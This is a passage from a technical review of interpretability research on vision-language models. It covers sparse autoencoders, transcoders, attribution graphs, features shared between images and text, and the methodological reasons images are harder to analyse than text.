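Each concept has its own direction, but no neuron is specific to one concept. Switching off neuron 2 doesn't affect how horses are represented, but it makes invoices and tumours indistinguishable. A researcher who tested only medical images and satellite photographs might mistake neuron 2 for a medical neuron.

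A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the concepts from the mixture. It converts a hidden state x into a much longer list of features f and then reconstructs x from them:

f = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)
x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Training makes the reconstruction x̂ as close as possible to x while allowing only a few features to be active at once. Each feature's direction in the hidden state is a column of W_d. In the example, a well-trained autoencoder with three features would find the directions for horses, invoices and tumours. Researchers have used such dictionaries of directions to read and steer hidden states in text-only models. *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues, 2026) cites work that corrects faulty reasoning in this way.

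### How many features do images and text share?

Multimodal dictionaries have become large. *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models* (2024) describes one with 131,072 features, 256 of them active at a time, for layer 25 of an 8-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT. Doubling the number of features did not lower the training loss.

A dictionary learned from text alone doesn't seem to be enough for images. According to *SAE-V* (2025), a dictionary trained on both text and images reconstructed the hidden states better in every model tested. In LLaVA-NeXT-7B, it also had more features active at a time, 192.5 on average against 94.5 for the text-trained dictionary, which may explain part of the improvement. In Chameleon-7B, the text-trained dictionary had abnormally many active features, probably because it had never been trained on image tokens.

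Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025), in *Line of Sight*, trained dictionaries on images and text in LLaVA-NeXT. They report that the model represents the two modalities quite separately but shares more representations in deeper layers. They also found directions for many ImageNet classes, and editing at least some of these directions changed the model's output.

*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) compares the 1 per cent of features in LLaVA-1.5 that are most active for pictures of a class with the 1 per cent most active for text about it. The two sets overlapped for most of the classes examined, which the paper presents as a preliminary, qualitative result. Random sets of this size would share only about 1 per cent of their members, so a consistent overlap is unlikely to be chance, but features that are active on every input would also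 produce it. Comparing pictures of dogs with text about trucks would show how much of the overlap is specific to the class.

These results can all be true of a model with mostly separate features and a smaller shared group. They don't give a single percentage for the shared group, which would be hard to define because it would change with the layer and with how active a feature must be in each modality to count as shared. A feature that is active in both modalities also doesn't necessarily have the same meaning in each, since it could be active on pictures of horses and on the word "however".

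In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter measure, the Bridge Score. It identifies pairs of features that are active together on matching images and captions and also point in similar directions. In CLIP, SigLIP and two other models that match images with text, they found a space organised by modality but connected by such pairs. These models don't generate answers, so we would have to apply the measure inside a language model to learn which features LLaVA shares between a picture and its description.

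Krojer and colleagues think that trained methods, including the sparse autoencoders of Venhoff and colleagues (2025), have not settled whether image tokens are interpretable. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of directions, but researchers still have to work out what each direction means.

### From features to circuits

A sparse autoencoder shows which features a hidden state contains but not how a layer computed them. To study that computation, researchers use a transcoder, which receives the same input as a feed-forward network and learns to approximate the network's output with a few active features. Replacing every feed-forward network with a transcoder gives a version of the model whose intermediate steps are features.

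One can then draw an attribution graph, a map of how these features affect each other and the answer. Its nodes are input tokens, active features, possible output words and the errors the transcoders make. The strength of a connection is

A = activation of the source × weight from source to target

If a feature for "reddish sphere" has an activation of 4 and the connection from it to a feature for "Mars" has a weight of 0.5, it contributes 2 to the "Mars" feature's input. The contributions of all incoming connections add up to that input. To make the sum exact, the method freezes attention weights and other non-linear steps at their values for one prompt. A graph therefore explains a single answer, but not why the attention weights were higher for some positions than others.

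Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used such graphs in 2025 to study how a text-only model does arithmetic. They found features for ranges of numbers and for patterns based on remainders. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Yang, Xiong and colleagues applied the method to Gemma 3 4B and found similar features for numerals in pictures. When a picture showed "1 + 2", for instance, features that respond to a drawn "3" became active in the middle layers.

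They also report that features combining a visual and a verbal concept appear only from about layer 20 of 34. This agrees with the growing overlap in LLaVA-NeXT and with the multimodal neurons that Xu and colleagues found in late layers. For a picture of a hand with six fingers, their graph suggests that strong "hand" features activated "five" and outweighed the features for counting.

To test a circuit, Yang and colleagues showed the model an image of Mars with the prompt "This is the planet". When they suppressed the visual features for Mars and switched on those they had found for Earth, later features and the output changed to Earth. This is good evidence that the features affect the answer. However, they made these interventions in the version with transcoders, not in the original model, and judged the results by inspection. People also grouped the features by hand, which the team acknowledges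 makes quantitative evaluation difficult. The team also acknowledges that it often can't tell a feature that performs a calculation from one that represents its result.

Damianos and colleagues compared transcoders with sparse autoencoders in the same model. Both reproduced about 95 per cent of the variance in the feed-forward networks' output. For a word in a caption, they used each method to rank the image patches and then removed the top ten. In the examples, removing the patches found with transcoders lowered the word's probability more than removing those found with sparse autoencoders.

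The control paired questions such as "What is 20 + 30?" with unrelated photographs, and removing the ten highest-ranked patches had almost no effect on the answers. But removing any ten patches would probably have had no effect on such questions, so the control doesn't show whether the method ranks the right patches when the picture matters.

They also used the shape of the graphs to predict hallucinations. From features such as the average distance between connected tokens, a simple classifier distinguished 100 hallucinated answers from 50 correct ones with an AUC of 0.68, which the team calls a modest signal. (An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 means that every hallucinated answer ranks above every correct one.) Predicting hallucinations may not require a graph. Basu and colleagues found that LLaVA's own confidence predicted correct answers with an AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.63 for attention.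 These figures aren't directly comparable with the classifier's because the models and questions differ, but confidence would be the natural baseline for it.

### Why images are harder

One difficulty is that image positions have no correct next word. In a sentence, researchers can check the model's prediction at each token. If a transcoder loses something important about the word "Canada", the model may predict the next words badly, and researchers can see the error right away. But a dictionary that reproduces 95 per cent of an image token's variance may still miss a detail needed to answer one question, and researchers would notice the loss only by asking that question.

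Patches also lack agreed labels. It is easy to see that a feature is active on the word "horse", but a patch may show part of a horse, a fence and some grass. Yang and colleagues tried to find the relevant regions by following the vision encoder's attention, but the maps took up about two terabytes for 28,000 images and sometimes failed to mark the right place. Xu and colleagues' automated descriptions also scored lower for visual neurons than for text neurons.

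Image-only test data are scarce, but a text-only model can process pure Spanish, pure Chinese and pure code, which made the experiment in *Decodable But Not Detachable* possible. In three models, the researchers excluded the 0.1 per cent of neurons that are most active overall, then switched off the 2 per cent most selective for English, Spanish, Chinese or code. Compared with removing random neurons, this raised the average loss by 1.8 to 3.4 nats (units of the natural logarithm) on the language whose neurons were switched off, and changed it by at most 0.06 on the other three. Studies of image and text neurons have not shown this kind of dissociation.

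An image task always comes with an instruction, which is why MINER had to keep the prompt fixed for some datasets.

Neuron-level explanations of text-only models also have limits. The same researchers looked for neurons specific to academic subjects such as biomedicine, and none of 939,008 had more than 60 per cent of its activity in a single subject, although a simple classifier could identify the subject with over 85 per cent accuracy. They suggest that specialised neurons develop only where the training data differ token by token, as languages do. It isn't obvious whether X-rays and street scenes are more like two languages or two subjects. Even the best-known text result is in dispute. The paper cites a 2026 study by Le and Li in which the neurons selected by Tang and colleagues' entropy method had almost no language-specific effect.

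The number of image positions adds to the work. Restoring every position in every layer takes 320 runs for a 10-token prompt in a 32-layer model, and 18,432 for 576 image tokens. Many image tokens also contain similar information, so restoring one of them may change nothing. Circuit tracing has the same problem. With 48 active features per token, as in the transcoders of Yang and colleagues, the numbers over 34 layers are

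10 text tokens: 10 × 48 × 34 = 16,320
256 image tokens: 256 × 48 × 34 = 417,792

The team kept at most 7,500 features per graph and still saw many near-duplicates among them. Calculating a graph took 20 minutes on one H100 GPU, but collecting the examples needed to interpret about 1,000 of its features took 20 hours of GPU time.

Most of the neuron studies examine a few open models with around 7 billion parameters, often LLaVA and InstructBLIP with the same language model, and both studies of attribution graphs use Gemma 3 4B. Models with other designs can behave differently. In the restoration experiments of Bhutani and colleagues, repair stopped at a similar layer on two benchmarks for six of the seven models. For the seventh, Gemma 4 12B, which has no vision encoder, it stopped four layers later on one benchmark than on the other.

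### Gaps that came from the tool

Some of the difference between text and images may be due to the methods. Older lenses suggested that few image tokens were readable, but the contextual lens made most of them readable. In BLIP, the layers that appeared important shifted from the end of the network to the middle when picture pairs replaced noise. The separation between image and text features may also be partly due to the methods. Image vectors are longer than text vectors and have a large part in common, which may lead a dictionary to learn two versions of one concept. Retraining the dictionary after removing the common part and equalising the lengths would test this.

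The tools have also developed quickly. In February 2025, *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* described causal tracing in multimodal models as "relatively limited" and referred to work on language models for circuit extraction. By early 2026, Nikankin and colleagues and Yang and colleagues had each published multimodal circuits.

However, better ways of reading hidden states don't replace causal tests. Bhutani and colleagues also applied trained classifiers and the logit lens to the hidden states of five of their models. Both methods could still extract information from layers where restoring the image tokens no longer changed the answer.
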